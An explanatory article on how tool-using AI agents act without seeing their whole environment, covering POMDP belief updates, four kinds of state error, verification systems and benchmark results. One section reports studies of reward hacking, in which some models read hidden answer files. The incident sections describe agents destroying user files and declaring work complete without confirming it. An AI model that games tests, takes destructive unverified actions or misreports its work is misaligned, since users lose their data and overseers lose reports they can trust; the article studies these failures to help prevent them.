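# Unknown environment state and partial observability in tool-using AI agents

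## What a tool-using agent can and cannot observe

A tool-using AI agent is a program that connects a large language model to software tools, which are commands that search files, query databases, operate web pages or send messages. The model receives text, and in some products screenshots, and writes text, some of which the program runs as commands. The model's only information about the files, databases and other systems it works with comes from its training, its instructions and the output of its commands. That output covers a small part of the systems the agent can change, and some of it is wrong or out of date by the time the model uses it.

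Partial observability is decision theorists' term for having to act without seeing the whole state of the environment. The mathematics goes back to the 1960s, and for decades its standard example was a robot lost in a building. An agent with access to a company's files is in a similar position, except that one wrong command can permanently destroy work.

For example, a user might ask an agent to delete an old project folder on a shared server. The agent lists the folder and gets back forty file names with sizes and dates. The listing does not show which running programs use the folder, who else is editing a file in it, or whether a backup exists. All three affect whether deleting the folder is a good idea, and the agent cannot learn any of them by listing the folder again.

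### The agent loop

Anthropic's developer guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes agents as language models "using tools in a loop". *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how that loop works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a message for the user, which ends the turn, or a request for a tool call. Codex runs the requested call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of these rounds.

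Deleting a folder might take three model calls. In the first, the model outputs a request for a directory listing. In the second, its prompt includes the listing, and it outputs a request to delete the folder. The standard Unix delete command prints nothing when it succeeds, so the third prompt contains an empty result, and the model tells the user that the folder is gone.

Environment state, observation, context and belief are easy to confuse. The environment state is the actual condition, at a given moment, of the files, pages, databases and systems that the agent can affect, including open programs and backups. An observation is what a tool call returns, such as the forty names in a folder listing. The context is all the text the model has when it chooses its next action: instructions, earlier actions and earlier observations. The belief is what the agent takes the environment state to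 be, whether or not it has written this down. For example, an agent that deletes the folder without mentioning whether anyone is using it has acted on the belief that nobody is.

An agent's observations can differ from the actual state of its environment even when they look complete. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a desktop agent that had to send a greeting on WhatsApp. The agent typed the text, located the send button on the screen and clicked there. But its own small, transparent status window covered the button, and the operating system delivered the click to that window, so the message was never sent. The tool had given the model the button's coordinates but not which window would receive the click.

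The model receives some facts about the environment without requesting them. Codex puts the current working directory and the file and network permissions into the first prompt, and appends a new message if either changes. It sends no such message when a colleague opens a file in the folder. The model can also lose information it was given earlier. It can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation nears the limit, the program replaces it with a summary, a step called compaction. Anthropic warns that aggressive compaction can drop details that turn out to matter later, and that models recall material less accurately as the context grows, even when it all fits. If the user mentioned twenty steps ago that the folder holds last year's invoices, that remark may no longer be in the context when the model requests the deletion.

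### Read actions and write actions

A read action is a tool call meant to return information without changing the environment, such as listing a folder. A write action, such as deleting that folder, changes the environment. The deletion can be undone only if a backup exists, so an agent that does not know whether there is a backup does not know whether the deletion would be permanent.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents*, explain that a program can undo an agent's pointless or mistaken read by deleting that step from the history, because the read left the environment unchanged. But deleting a write from the history does not restore the record it changed. In their system, a small model drafts the steps and runs its reads immediately but stops at the first write, which goes ahead only after a much larger model has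 reviewed the draft. On two sets of customer-service tasks, the pair completed 86.0% and 87.7%, compared with 86.0% and 88.6% for the large model alone, and took roughly half as long. Results were weaker on long business workflows, where the pair closed 44% of the gap between the small model and the large one.

All this requires software that can tell a write from a read. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting models to tools, lets a tool's maker label it as read-only or destructive, so that the user's program can, for instance, list files without confirmation but ask before deleting them. The standard treats an unlabeled tool as one that may both change and destroy things. The labels are only hints, though. A server can falsely label a tool read-only when it deletes files, and programs vary in how strictly they apply the cautious defaults. A single label also cannot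 describe the shell tool of a coding agent such as Codex, because the tool accepts any command and can either list a folder or delete it.

### The POMDP and a worked belief update

Most formal work on the problem uses the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a six-part model that *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought from operations research into artificial intelligence. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the action, not on how that state was reached.

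| Symbol | Meaning | In the folder job |
|---|---|---|
| S | the possible states | every combination of files, running programs, editors and backups |
| A | the actions | list, check for open files, delete, ask the user, do nothing |
| T(s, a, s′) | transition probability: the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′ | the delete command removes everything, or fails on a file that a program holds open |
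| Ω | the possible observations | a listing, an error message, an empty result, the user's reply |
| O(s′, a, o) | observation probability: the chance of observing o when action a has led to state s′ | a check for open files misses a program on another machine |
| R(s, a) | reward | a little for freed disk space, a large loss if the only copy goes |

Even simple commands have uncertain effects on the environment. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an instruction to turn off the lights that works 90% of the time and otherwise leaves them on because of a network delay or a system error.

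The agent in a POMDP never receives the state s. It keeps a belief state b, which assigns a probability to every possible state, and after each action a and observation o it computes a new one by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The calculation finds where the action could have led from each state the agent thought possible, weights each result by how likely it was to produce what the agent then observed, and divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

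Reduce the folder to two states, "in use" and "free", and suppose that the agent starts with a 20% probability of "in use" (all the figures here are illustrative). The file listing looks the same in both states. It therefore multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, and the belief stays at 20%. Now the agent runs a command that reports open files. Say that the command reports one 90% of the time when the folder is in use, and 5% of the time when it is free, because a search indexer happens to be passing through. It reports nothing:

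- in use: 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02
- free: 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76
- new probability of "in use": 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.76) ≈ 0.026

One well-chosen read has cut the estimated risk from 20% to under 3%. If the command had reported an open file, the estimate would have risen to about 82%.

This calculation left out the transition term because the check itself changes nothing. But other people keep working after the check. Suppose that each minute there is a 1% chance that someone starts using a free folder, and that nobody who starts then stops. If the agent waits half an hour before deleting the folder, the probability that the folder is in use rises to about 28%, which is higher than before the check.

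Memory of past actions matters too. In an example from Kaelbling and colleagues, a robot is on one of four squares in a row. It can recognise the goal square, but the other three look identical. At first it considers each of those three equally likely. After trying twice to move east without seeing the goal, it assigns a 73.6% probability to being on the easternmost square. A robot that reacted only to its latest observation would have learned nothing about which of the three it was on.

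They also reject simply acting on the most probable state. If the probability of "in use" is 20%, an agent that keeps only the most probable state, "free", would go ahead and delete. Keeping the 20% gives the agent a reason to check.

The theory of partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs) draws no line between actions that change the world and actions that gather information, because in general every action does both. A robot can find out that it is in a dead end by crashing into the wall. Similarly, a software agent can find out whether any program needs a folder by deleting it. A POMDP rules out such tests through its reward function, which heavily penalizes the crash. Designers of software agents can seldom specify that function, so they use the distinction between reads and writes as a rough substitute.

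### The context in place of the belief

A language-model agent usually doesn't keep probabilities for the possible states of its environment. The classical method assumes a complete and correct model of how the world behaves, but nobody can list every state of a company's file server, let alone the probability of moving from one to another. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026) follows the common practice of using the history of actions and observations as the belief state, since the model already bases its choices on that history.

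In principle, keeping the full history in context loses nothing, because a POMDP's belief state is a summary of that history. In practice, the agent still has to infer the current state from the evidence. The context may contain both the empty report on open files and an earlier remark that two colleagues work from other machines, but no explicit step combines them. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) describes many agents as leaving the model to infer the belief state implicitly while it chooses its next action.

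An agent that correctly judges its state may still choose an unsuitable action. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studies this in a small grid world whose entire layout the model receives as text, so nothing is hidden. The researchers estimate the model's belief about its situation from its internal activations and compare it with the move the model makes. The comparison distinguishes an agent that has misjudged its state from one that acts inconsistently with information it has. Better tools would help only an agent that lacked information.

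When agents write their beliefs down, they tend to write them as settled facts. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that gets several timeouts from an online service and stores a note that the service has failed. The cause may have been a temporary limit on requests, but the agent now avoids the service, so it never makes the observation that would correct the note. *Agent-BRACE* (2026) uses a more cautious format that marks each statement with a word such as "confirmed", "probable" or "possible". In the folder example, the forty files would be marked "confirmed" and a backup only "possible".

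### Four errors about the environment

A belief about the environment can go wrong in four ways:

- Assumed state: the agent acts on a belief that no observation supports. It deletes the folder because old projects usually have backups, and never looks for one.
- Overlooked state: the fact is in the context and the action ignores it. The listing includes a lock file, which an office program creates while someone has a document open, and the agent deletes the folder anyway.
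- Unconfirmed effect: the agent believes that it made a change but has not checked. The delete command times out halfway, and the agent reports that the folder is gone.
- Stale state: the belief was correct when the agent looked and has since become false. Nobody was using the folder at ten o'clock, a colleague opened a file at twenty past, and the agent deletes at half past.

The same wrong belief can have more than one of these origins. In the opening example of *StateWise* (2026), a coding agent's memory lists a protected branch (a line of development in a shared code base) as unprotected, and the agent runs a force-push, a command that overwrites the shared version. The record may be out of date or may have been false from the start, and the model cannot tell which. A timestamp would show that a record is old, but not that it was false when written.

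Tools can also cause such errors. Shao and colleagues confirmed 335 failures in 40 open-source applications whose agents operate graphical interfaces, and looked for the cause in the tools. In 26.3% of the failures, the tools gave the model a missing, wrong, stale or incomplete picture of the screen. In another 18.2%, the status that the tools reported no longer matched the live system. In the remaining 55.5%, the software went ahead with a step that was invalid or was making no progress. Of the 335 failures, 119 produced wrong behaviour with no crash or error to stop the run. These figures measure how widespread the flaws are in the code, but are little guide to how often an agent fails per task, because the researchers started from 99 confirmed defects and then searched the other applications for the same mistakes.

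### Act, look, ask or hold back

An agent that lacks a fact can act on its current belief, probe, ask a person, or hold back and tell the user why. A probe is a read action made to check one particular belief. For example, before deleting a folder, an agent might search the backup server for a copy.

A probe takes time, and is worth running only if its result could change what the agent does next. A question takes up someone's attention, and that person may not know the answer. For example, the user who ordered the deletion may never have heard of the nightly report that reads from the folder. But no command will reveal whether the user wants to keep the early drafts. Sometimes the agent can make its action easier to undo by moving the folder to a trash directory instead of deleting it. The move is still a write and still breaks the nightly report, but someone can reverse it in the morning.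 Holding back uses some disk space and leaves the job undone, but these are small drawbacks when the tools cannot reveal the missing fact and nobody is awake to answer.

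## Facts assumed or overlooked before an action

An agent must notice that it lacks a fact before it can choose between acting, looking, asking and holding back, and often it doesn't. In the folder example, the agent that assumed a backup existed needed one more read, but the agent that ignored the lock file had already made the right read, so another would not have helped. Because the remedies differ, researchers have tried to define the two errors precisely and count them separately.

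### Defining the two errors

Every write action depends on facts about the environment, which programmers call its preconditions. For example, deleting a folder is harmless only if nobody is using it and a copy exists elsewhere. An assumed state is a precondition that the agent relies on without an observation to support it. An overlooked state is a fact in the context that should have changed the action but didn't. This excludes most of the thousands of facts in a long task's context, which the agent is right to ignore.

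*ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) derives both errors from a single condition. The paper calls a context "action-ready" for a proposed write if it contains the information the write depends on and the write is consistent with that information. This information includes which tool can do the job, the correct values to pass to it, and any constraints on the task. An "incomplete" gap, where some of this information is missing, corresponds roughly to an assumed state. In an "overlooked" gap, the information is present but the write contradicts it.

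An agent may act on an assumption that happens to be true. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, discuss an agent that has to refund a duplicate charge, C2. Suppose the agent looks up a different charge, C1, sees $49.99, and refunds $49.99 on C2. The amounts match and the refund succeeds. By their rule, an action is supported only if the agent has established every required fact, about the right object, before it acts. This refund is unsupported because the agent never looked at C2. A test that checked only the final account balance would still pass the agent, even though it could refund the wrong amount to the next customer.

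Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *StateMirror*, count only false assumptions. They list the conditions that an action takes for granted, φ(a), and test each one against the current state s. The conditions that turn out false form a set:

H(a, s) = { p in φ(a) : p is false in s }

Under one definition, an action is a hallucinated tool call if it assumes anything false about the environment. For example, a coding agent writes a script that imports `DVC` from the package `dvc`. The script correctly assumes that the package exists, but wrongly assumes that it defines `DVC`. A program can run this test on thousands of actions. However, the test misses unchecked assumptions that happen to be true, and it doesn't distinguish an agent that never listed a directory from one that listed it and disregarded the result.

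### Inference, ambiguity and invention

A reasonable inference starts from something the agent has observed in its current environment. If the newest file in a folder is four years old and a check reports no open files, the agent may conclude that the folder is probably not in use. The conclusion could be wrong, but the observations make it more likely. "Old projects usually have backups" is a generalization from training, and the agent has seen no evidence for or against it on this server. If the agent would have held a belief with the same confidence before its first tool call, the belief is probably an assumption.

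Statements by the user fall between observed facts and assumptions. If the user says that a backup exists, the agent has the user's word but has not observed the backup itself. Lin, Cao and colleagues accept facts given in the task as evidence. This seems sensible for most work, since an agent that rechecked everything its user said would be slow and irritating.

When an instruction is ambiguous, the missing fact is what the user wants. If a user asks an agent to delete "the old project" and the server holds two old projects, a directory listing can't show which one the user meant. A system that checks actions against the environment can get stuck on such cases. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) proposes treating a recurring objection as a sign that the agent should ask the user.

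Assumed states also differ from the facts that chatbots invent. If a chatbot makes up a court case, a reader can look it up. But an agent's false belief may appear only as a file path or an account number inside a command. The environment often responds to the command with an error message, which is inconvenient but informative. Shan and colleagues found that coding agents needed a median of three further steps and about 22,400 tokens (the word fragments that models process) to recover from a false assumption. In 30.3% of the episodes they traced, the agent never successfully retried what it had attempted.

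Sometimes a mistaken assumption produces no error message. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested several ways for an agent to specify where a code edit should go. When the agent used a line number and the file had shifted by one line, the edit silently corrupted the file 99.1% of the time.

### A convention that holds in 99 of 100 repositories

Suppose that in 99 of 100 code repositories, a directory named "build" contains only files that the software can regenerate. An agent that needs disk space deletes "build" without opening it. The directory's contents are an assumed state by the definition above, because the 99% describes repositories in general and the agent would have been just as confident about "build" before its first tool call.

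Using the convention is not always a mistake, even though the belief behind it is unsupported under the definition. Whether the belief is worth checking depends on what happens if it is false. If the agent only wanted to read a log file in "build", a wrong guess would produce an error message and take an extra step or two. But an occasional repository may keep hand-written scripts in that directory. Deleting them could destroy someone's work, and listing the directory first takes about a second.

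Small risks also add up over a long task. The runs that Shan and colleagues studied averaged about 27 tool calls. If each call relied on a different convention that holds 99% of the time, and the conventions failed independently, about 24% of runs would include at least one false assumption.

It is also unclear whether an agent that is 99% confident is right 99% of the time. Jiang and colleagues observe that agents skip checks when they are confident enough, even if that confidence isn't justified in the current environment. And a repository can show early signs that it is unusual. In an example from Shan and colleagues, an agent tried to import a module from "textual.src" when the directories were arranged the other way round, as "src/textual". If the agent had already listed those directories, assuming the usual layout would count as overlooking state, because the evidence against that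 layout was in the context.

### How often agents make these errors

The largest count comes from Shan and colleagues, who examined 4,398 runs of SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, on problems in Python repositories. They found at least one false assumption in 46.6% of the failed runs and 32.3% of the successful ones. More than 85% of the false assumptions concerned files and directories or the names of Python packages and functions. A program can check all of these in advance.

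Failed runs were almost twice as long as successful ones, at about 30 calls against 16, so they had more chances to go wrong. The per-call rates are much closer, at 8.2% for failed runs and 6.2% for successful ones. False assumptions are clearly common, but these figures don't show that they cause most failures.

To find out why agents fail, Jiang and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, in a simple loop that alternates written reasoning with actions, and examined 30 randomly chosen failed runs from each of two benchmarks. AppWorld simulates nine everyday apps, including email, shopping and payments. ALFWorld is a text game about household chores, such as putting a clean apple on a desk.

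| Main cause of failure | AppWorld | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Required fact never acquired | 11 of 30 (36.7%) | 8 of 30 (26.7%) |
| Fact present but unused | 10 of 30 (33.3%) | 20 of 30 (66.7%) |
| Other | 9 of 30 (30.0%) | 2 of 30 (6.7%) |

These samples are very small. A 95% confidence interval for 11 runs out of 30 is about 22% to 54%, so the AppWorld sample cannot show which of the two errors is more common.

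The labels should also be read with some caution. For AppWorld, the model Claude Opus 4.6 read each log together with the grading report and chose a main cause from seven options, which also covered faulty reasoning, misused tools and misread instructions. For ALFWorld, a script sorted the runs by how far they had got. It recorded a missing fact if the agent never saw enough of the objects it needed, and an overlooked fact if the agent saw them but failed to pick them up, clean them or deliver them. An agent that found the apple it needed and then wandered in circles until it ran out of steps would therefore count as having overlooked a fact, even if none of its actions contradicted anything in its context. We should probably treat the 66.7% as an upper estimate, and the AppWorld labels as closer to the definitions.

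Jiang and colleagues describe two recurring patterns among the failures involving missing facts. In one, the agent assumes content it has not read. It finds the right note or record but doesn't open it, and writes code for the format it expects. It may also pass a value called "card_id" when the system's name for it is "payment_card_id". In the other pattern, the agent uses only the tools it already knows. One agent had to delete a payment card from all the user's apps. It deleted the card from one app and assumed that no other app stored it, without checking what the other apps could do.

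Two explanations have been suggested for why agents overlook facts, drawing on earlier research into how models handle long inputs. The fact may have entered the context many steps before the action that needs it. Or it may have arrived in a form that is hard to use, either buried in a long response or only implied, as when a tool returns a success code without showing the resulting state.

Models much stronger than GPT-5-mini also act too early. Lin, Cao and colleagues tested five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each in two agent programs, on tasks that required exactly one write. In 37.0% to 66.9% of the runs where the agent attempted the write, it did so before establishing every required fact. When agents had all the facts, they chose the right action 93% to 100% of the time in nine of the ten model-program combinations and 83% of the time in the tenth. So the weak point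 was the investigation rather than the choice of action. However, the benchmark's designers decided which facts each action required, and a run counted as premature even if the agent had drawn a fair inference from what it had seen.

A follow-up on 43 of these tasks, with three of the models, made one decisive record unavailable. The agents acted less often, but they still went ahead in 46.5% to 53.5% of runs. In 65 of the 66 runs where the agent went ahead, it called the affected tool at some point, though not necessarily before it acted. If the call came first, the agent had looked in the right place but disregarded the missing record.

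### A second model that checks each write

The system that Jiang and colleagues built, also called ACCORD, adds a second model that examines every write before it runs. They illustrate the problem with a shopping assistant. The user asks it to order the items on a checklist that arrived by email, but the cart already contains three unrelated items from earlier browsing. An ordinary agent orders the whole cart. ACCORD would handle the order roughly like this:

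1. The main agent proposes to order everything in the cart.
2. Placing an order is a write, so the program holds it back and sends the proposal to the second model, along with the user's instruction and the log of the task so far.
3. The second model searches the log for facts that bear on the order. It finds nothing about the cart's contents, so it requests them. It can make only read-only calls.
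4. The cart turns out to hold three items that are not on the checklist. The second model rejects the order, and the program adds the evidence to the main agent's context.
5. The main agent filters the cart against the checklist and proposes an order for the matching items. The second model approves it.

If the main agent had listed the cart ten steps earlier and forgotten about it, the second model could quote that listing without reading the cart again, so the same procedure handles both errors. It can't reveal whether the user would also have liked the three extra items, but the instruction mentions only the checklist, and the user can easily order the extra items later.

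Jiang and colleagues tell the second model to include evidence in its rejections but not its own opinions. In AppWorld, the program recognizes writes by the type of web request and also treats the agent's final answer as a write. In one example, the second model recounts the user's playlists before the agent reports that there are 23. If the second model has checked and still can't tell whether an action is correct, it is told to approve it. The program also limits the number of rejections, and once the limit is reached, the write goes ahead. These settings keep the agent from stalling on a benchmark, but they seem too permissive for an irreversible deletion.

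ALFWorld uses a simpler version without approval or rejection. Before each action, the second model reports what the agent has observed, which objects named in the task it has not yet seen, and which places it has not visited. The instructions forbid common-sense guesses, such as assuming that apples are usually in the fridge.

ACCORD improved the results of every model tested. On the harder of AppWorld's two test sets, GPT-5-mini completed 62.6% of tasks with ACCORD, up from 42.0% without it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved from 73.4% to 84.2%, and the open-weight Qwen3.5-27B from 63.1% to 69.8%. In ALFWorld, GPT-5-mini solved 85 of 109 tasks with ACCORD and 77 without it.

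It is less clear how much of this came from the second model. ACCORD also adds two sets of instructions to the main agent's prompt. A "grounding" prompt tells the agent to inspect actual content instead of guessing its structure. An "exploration" prompt tells it to list the tools of every app before it starts. Jiang and colleagues tested these parts with GPT-5-mini:

| Setup | Easier AppWorld tasks completed | Harder AppWorld tasks completed |
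|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 63.7% | 42.0% |
| With exploration prompt | 61.9% | not reported |
| With grounding prompt | 69.6% | 54.2% |
| With both prompts | 72.0% | 60.4% |
| With both prompts and the second model | 78.0% | 62.6% |

On the harder tasks, the prompts account for 18.4 of the 20.6 points gained and the second model adds only 2.2, although Jiang and colleagues present the second model as the main mechanism and the prompts as support. The gains are more even on the easier tasks, with 8.3 points from the prompts and 6.0 from the second model. The comparison doesn't include the second model without the prompts, so the second model might add more on its own than it does on top of them.

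When used alone, the exploration prompt lowered the score by 1.8 points. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to timing. An agent that surveys its environment at the start can't look for facts relevant to a write it hasn't yet planned, and by the time it reaches that write, the useful facts may be far back in its context. This explanation is plausible, but such a small drop may also be due to chance.

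The evidence is better that checking requires observing the environment, not just more thought. Self-Refine, another method the researchers tested, has the model criticize and revise its own proposed writes without new observations. It lowered GPT-5-mini's score on the harder tasks from 42.0% to 40.1%, and the model often rejected a good action because of a wrong assumption about the environment. Even so, some of ACCORD's benefit may have little to do with missing facts. In one example from the second model's instructions, that model stops a $50 payment to correct an arithmetic error, since a $120 bill split four ways is $30 each.

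Reminding an agent of facts it has already seen is also less reliable than the shopping example might suggest. In their tasks with a missing record, Lin, Cao and colleagues presented all the relevant tool output to the agent. The number of runs that went ahead fell from 23 to 18, from 20 to 14 and from 23 to 13, each out of 43, but only the last drop was statistically clear. Agents became more cautious when the person making the request claimed that the missing record had already been checked and was satisfactory, and only 6, 10 and 6 runs went ahead.

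ACCORD adds model calls to each write and leads the agent to make more reads. By the tenth write on the easier tasks, GPT-5-mini had made an average of 40.2 reads with ACCORD, compared with 24.3 without it. The tool built by Shan and colleagues uses far less computation, because it checks file paths and package names with ordinary code, in a median of 1.5 milliseconds. It caught 72% of the false assumptions in their test set, and 94% of its warnings were correct. In live use on 79 tasks, it cut running time by 15.8% and token use by 11.8%, but the agent solved about as many tasks as before, so the tool mostly reduces wasted effort. It has no rule that could detect three unwanted items in a shopping cart.

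### Answers that agents find and don't use

Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, tested whether agents overlook facts by putting a complete solution to each task where it was hard to miss, then recording whether the agent came across it and whether the agent used it. They ran the test on AppWorld, Terminal-Bench (command-line jobs) and SWE-Bench Verified (real reported bugs in software projects). In Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench, the solution was a file called "solution.sh" in the agent's working directory. In AppWorld, it was an extra command, documented in its help text as returning the complete solution to the task.

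| Benchmark | Runs that came across the solution | Runs that used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | over 90% | under 7% |

The ranges cover OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7, and versions of Cohere's Command A Reasoning with additional training. "Used" includes merely opening the file. In AppWorld, the help text appeared in 97.5% of gpt-oss-120b's runs, and the model called the command in 0.5%.

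In Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench, "came across" often means only that the file name appeared in a directory listing. In those cases, the agent ignored a promising lead and never learned what the file contained. The AppWorld figures are more striking because the help text explained exactly what the command would do.

Engländer and colleagues call the missing ability "environmental curiosity", the capability to recognize and investigate relevant but unexpected observations. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) cite the study in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* but would reserve "curiosity" for systems that predict how the environment will respond and choose actions to improve those predictions. The two groups disagree about vocabulary and the design of future agents, but both accept that current agents find information and fail to act on it.

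The study identifies three factors that affect how often agents use the solutions.

- Available tools: with only a command line on SWE-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 17.4% of runs. With a dedicated file editor as well, it did so in 11.3%. The researchers suspect that agents with an editor go straight to editing and skip the step of examining their surroundings.
- Computation at the time of the task: when gpt-oss-120b had a high reasoning budget instead of a low one, its use of the solutions in Terminal-Bench rose from 11% to 37% of runs. In AppWorld it stayed close to zero at every budget.
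- Training data: a version of Command A trained narrowly on AppWorld tasks used the AppWorld solution in 3.7% of runs, compared with 6.3% for a version trained on a broader range of command-line tasks.

A prompt instruction to investigate every discovered file also raised the use of planted solutions in Terminal-Bench from 23% to 37%, and the success rate on the original benchmark, which has no planted solutions, from 40.0% to 44.5%. Engländer and colleagues conclude from results like this that the setups that maximize curiosity also perform best on ordinary tasks, which holds for the prompts they tried but not for the tools. The file editor made agents less likely to use a planted solution but better at fixing bugs on the original SWE-Bench. An agent with a good routine can evidently do well on a benchmark while paying little attention to surprises, at least if the benchmark contains few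 of them.

The researchers also tried three training methods meant to make agents respond more to what they see, including one that removed and restored files mid-task. None increased the agents' use of planted solutions.

### Whether ignoring the answer is honesty

An agent that ignores a file called "solution.sh" in this experiment might be behaving well, because the file looks like an answer key left behind by accident. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) treat leaving the answer alone as the correct behavior. They hid solutions to games such as Wordle in a file system and counted any reading of them as reward hacking, which means earning a good score through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task. GPT-5.4 never read the hidden solutions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read them in 1.8% of trials, and Grok 4.1 Fast read them in 56.3%. In their experiments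 with prompts, models exploited such loopholes less when the instructions forbade it.

To check whether agents were deliberately avoiding solutions, Engländer and colleagues had GLM-4.7 read what each agent wrote in the three turns after it came across a solution that it didn't use. No agent wrote that it suspected a trap. In 0.2% to 4.9% of the runs, depending on the model and benchmark, the agent wrote that it preferred to solve the task independently. In most of the rest, the agent never mentioned the solution. On SWE-Bench, this was true of more than 96% of the runs for both models examined.

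This evidence is good but incomplete, because an agent can leave a file alone for a reason it never writes down. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b mentioned the solution and then moved on in 44.6% of the runs in question, and in some of those it could have deliberately left the solution alone without saying why.

Another result from the same study seems more decisive. The researchers put the solution in "README.md", the standard name for a project's introductory notes. Nobody would consider it cheating to open a README. gpt-oss-120b used the README in 37.5% of Terminal-Bench runs and "solution.sh" in 37.1%. If agents had been avoiding "solution.sh" out of honesty, they should have opened the README much more often.

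The effect of reminders also suggests inattention. Use of the solution rose from 37% to 53% when agents received a message, at the moment of discovery, prompting them to consider whether anything they had observed might be relevant. The message did not mention the file or give permission to use it. Use rose to 95% when the task included an explicit instruction to find and run the file, but this is weaker evidence of inattention because the instruction also removes any scruple about cheating.

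For the models in this study, inattention is therefore the better explanation for most of the unused solutions. The same conclusion would not be safe for a model such as GPT-5.4, whose developers may have trained it to avoid such shortcuts. A fairer test of such models would plant a fact that an honest agent would have no reason to ignore, such as a note in the project folder saying that a colleague still needs the files.

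## Actions whose effects were never confirmed

An agent can verify every fact a write depends on and still be wrong afterward if it assumes the write worked. The write's effect is then unconfirmed, because the agent bases its new belief on the command it issued rather than on what happened.

An agent that doesn't confirm an action's effect does only part of the POMDP belief update. It predicts the states the action could have led to but never corrects that prediction with a new observation. It also tends to keep only the most likely result, so it goes from "creating a folder nearly always works" to "the folder exists".

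A command's own reply is an observation, and often it is enough. If a database returns the number of a record it has just created, few programmers would look the record up to be sure. The trouble starts when the reply is missing, unclear or misunderstood:

- Misread failure: the tool reports a problem, and the agent ignores the report or draws the wrong conclusion from it.
- Silent failure: nothing changes and no error appears, as when the desktop agent's click on WhatsApp's send button landed on its own status window.
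- Partial success: a request to add 100 rows to a database stops after 50. Repeating the whole request duplicates 50 rows, and moving on leaves 50 missing.
- Lost reply: the change went through, but the confirmation never reached the agent.

An agent can conclude that an action failed when it did far more than intended. *[Windows] Agent Shell*, a user's bug report on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, describes an agent that tried to delete one temporary folder. Because of the way Windows handles a backslash before a quotation mark, the command started deleting from the top of the drive. The system's log recorded about 210,000 deletions in roughly 40 seconds. The output contained an error code and a line stating that the temporary folder still existed, so the agent concluded that the cleanup had failed. It had looked only for the intended effect, although the same output already listed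 paths from all over the drive.

### The Gemini CLI incident

The best-known case involves Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* dates it to July 21, 2025. Anuraag Gupta, a product manager who was trying out the tool on Windows, asked it to rename the folder it was working in and move the contents to a new folder called "anuraag_xyz project". Gemini replied that it couldn't rename a folder from inside it, and proposed to create the new folder and move the files there. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) retells Gupta's account of what followed:

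| Command | What the agent believed | What happened, according to Gupta |
|---|---|---|
| Create the new folder next to the current one | The folder exists | The command failed and created nothing |
| Move all files to the new folder | The files are in the new folder | Windows took the missing folder's name as a new file name. Each file in turn received that name and overwrote the one before |
| List the original folder | The move worked, because the folder is empty | The files had left the folder but had not arrived anywhere |
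| Move the files back, at Gupta's request | The files are in the new folder and can be retrieved | There was no folder to retrieve them from |

The agent treated the third command, a listing of the original folder, as a check. Vanlightly, who read the transcript, reports in *Remediation* that the agent declared this stage of the work complete when it saw no files there. But the folder would be empty whether the files had been moved safely or destroyed, so the listing was not evidence of either. Listing the new folder would have settled the question.

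The agent may not have been able to make that listing. When Gupta asked for his files, it said security constraints prevented it from searching outside the project directory. If so, it had sent files to a place it could write to but not read. It could have created the new folder inside the project instead, or copied the files and deleted the originals only after someone had confirmed the copies.

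Most of this depends on Gupta's own account. Vanlightly notes that Gupta's blog post is no longer online, but a bug report Gupta filed with Google includes what he presented as the full transcript. The AI Incident Database calls that transcript "purported" and says the agent "allegedly" carried on as if the folder existed. The agent's later explanation, that the first command "likely failed silently", is a guess.

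Gupta's explanation of how the files vanished is the weakest part. In the post, he admitted to having "almost zero knowledge of how the Windows CLI tool actually works" and said that he had analyzed the commands with the help of AI. Programmers discussed the post on the forum Hacker News, and the copy of the thread on frontpage contains several objections:

- One commenter wrote that Windows refuses to move several files to a folder that doesn't exist and stops with an error. Another wrote that it creates the folder. Both contradict Gupta, and they also contradict each other.
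- The move command normally asks before it overwrites a file. It doesn't ask when a script runs it, however, and the agent may have run it that way.
- If each file overwrote the last, one file with the new folder's name should have survived. A commenter who looked for it in the command output found no trace of it.
- The new folder may have existed all along. One commenter read the transcript as showing that the agent moved the files to a folder one level up and then searched for them in the wrong place.

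We therefore don't know whether Windows overwrote the files, the agent's sandbox interfered, or the files were sitting in a folder nobody opened. The transcript better supports the simpler claim that the agent kept going without confirming that the new folder existed or held the files.

### Deleted home folders

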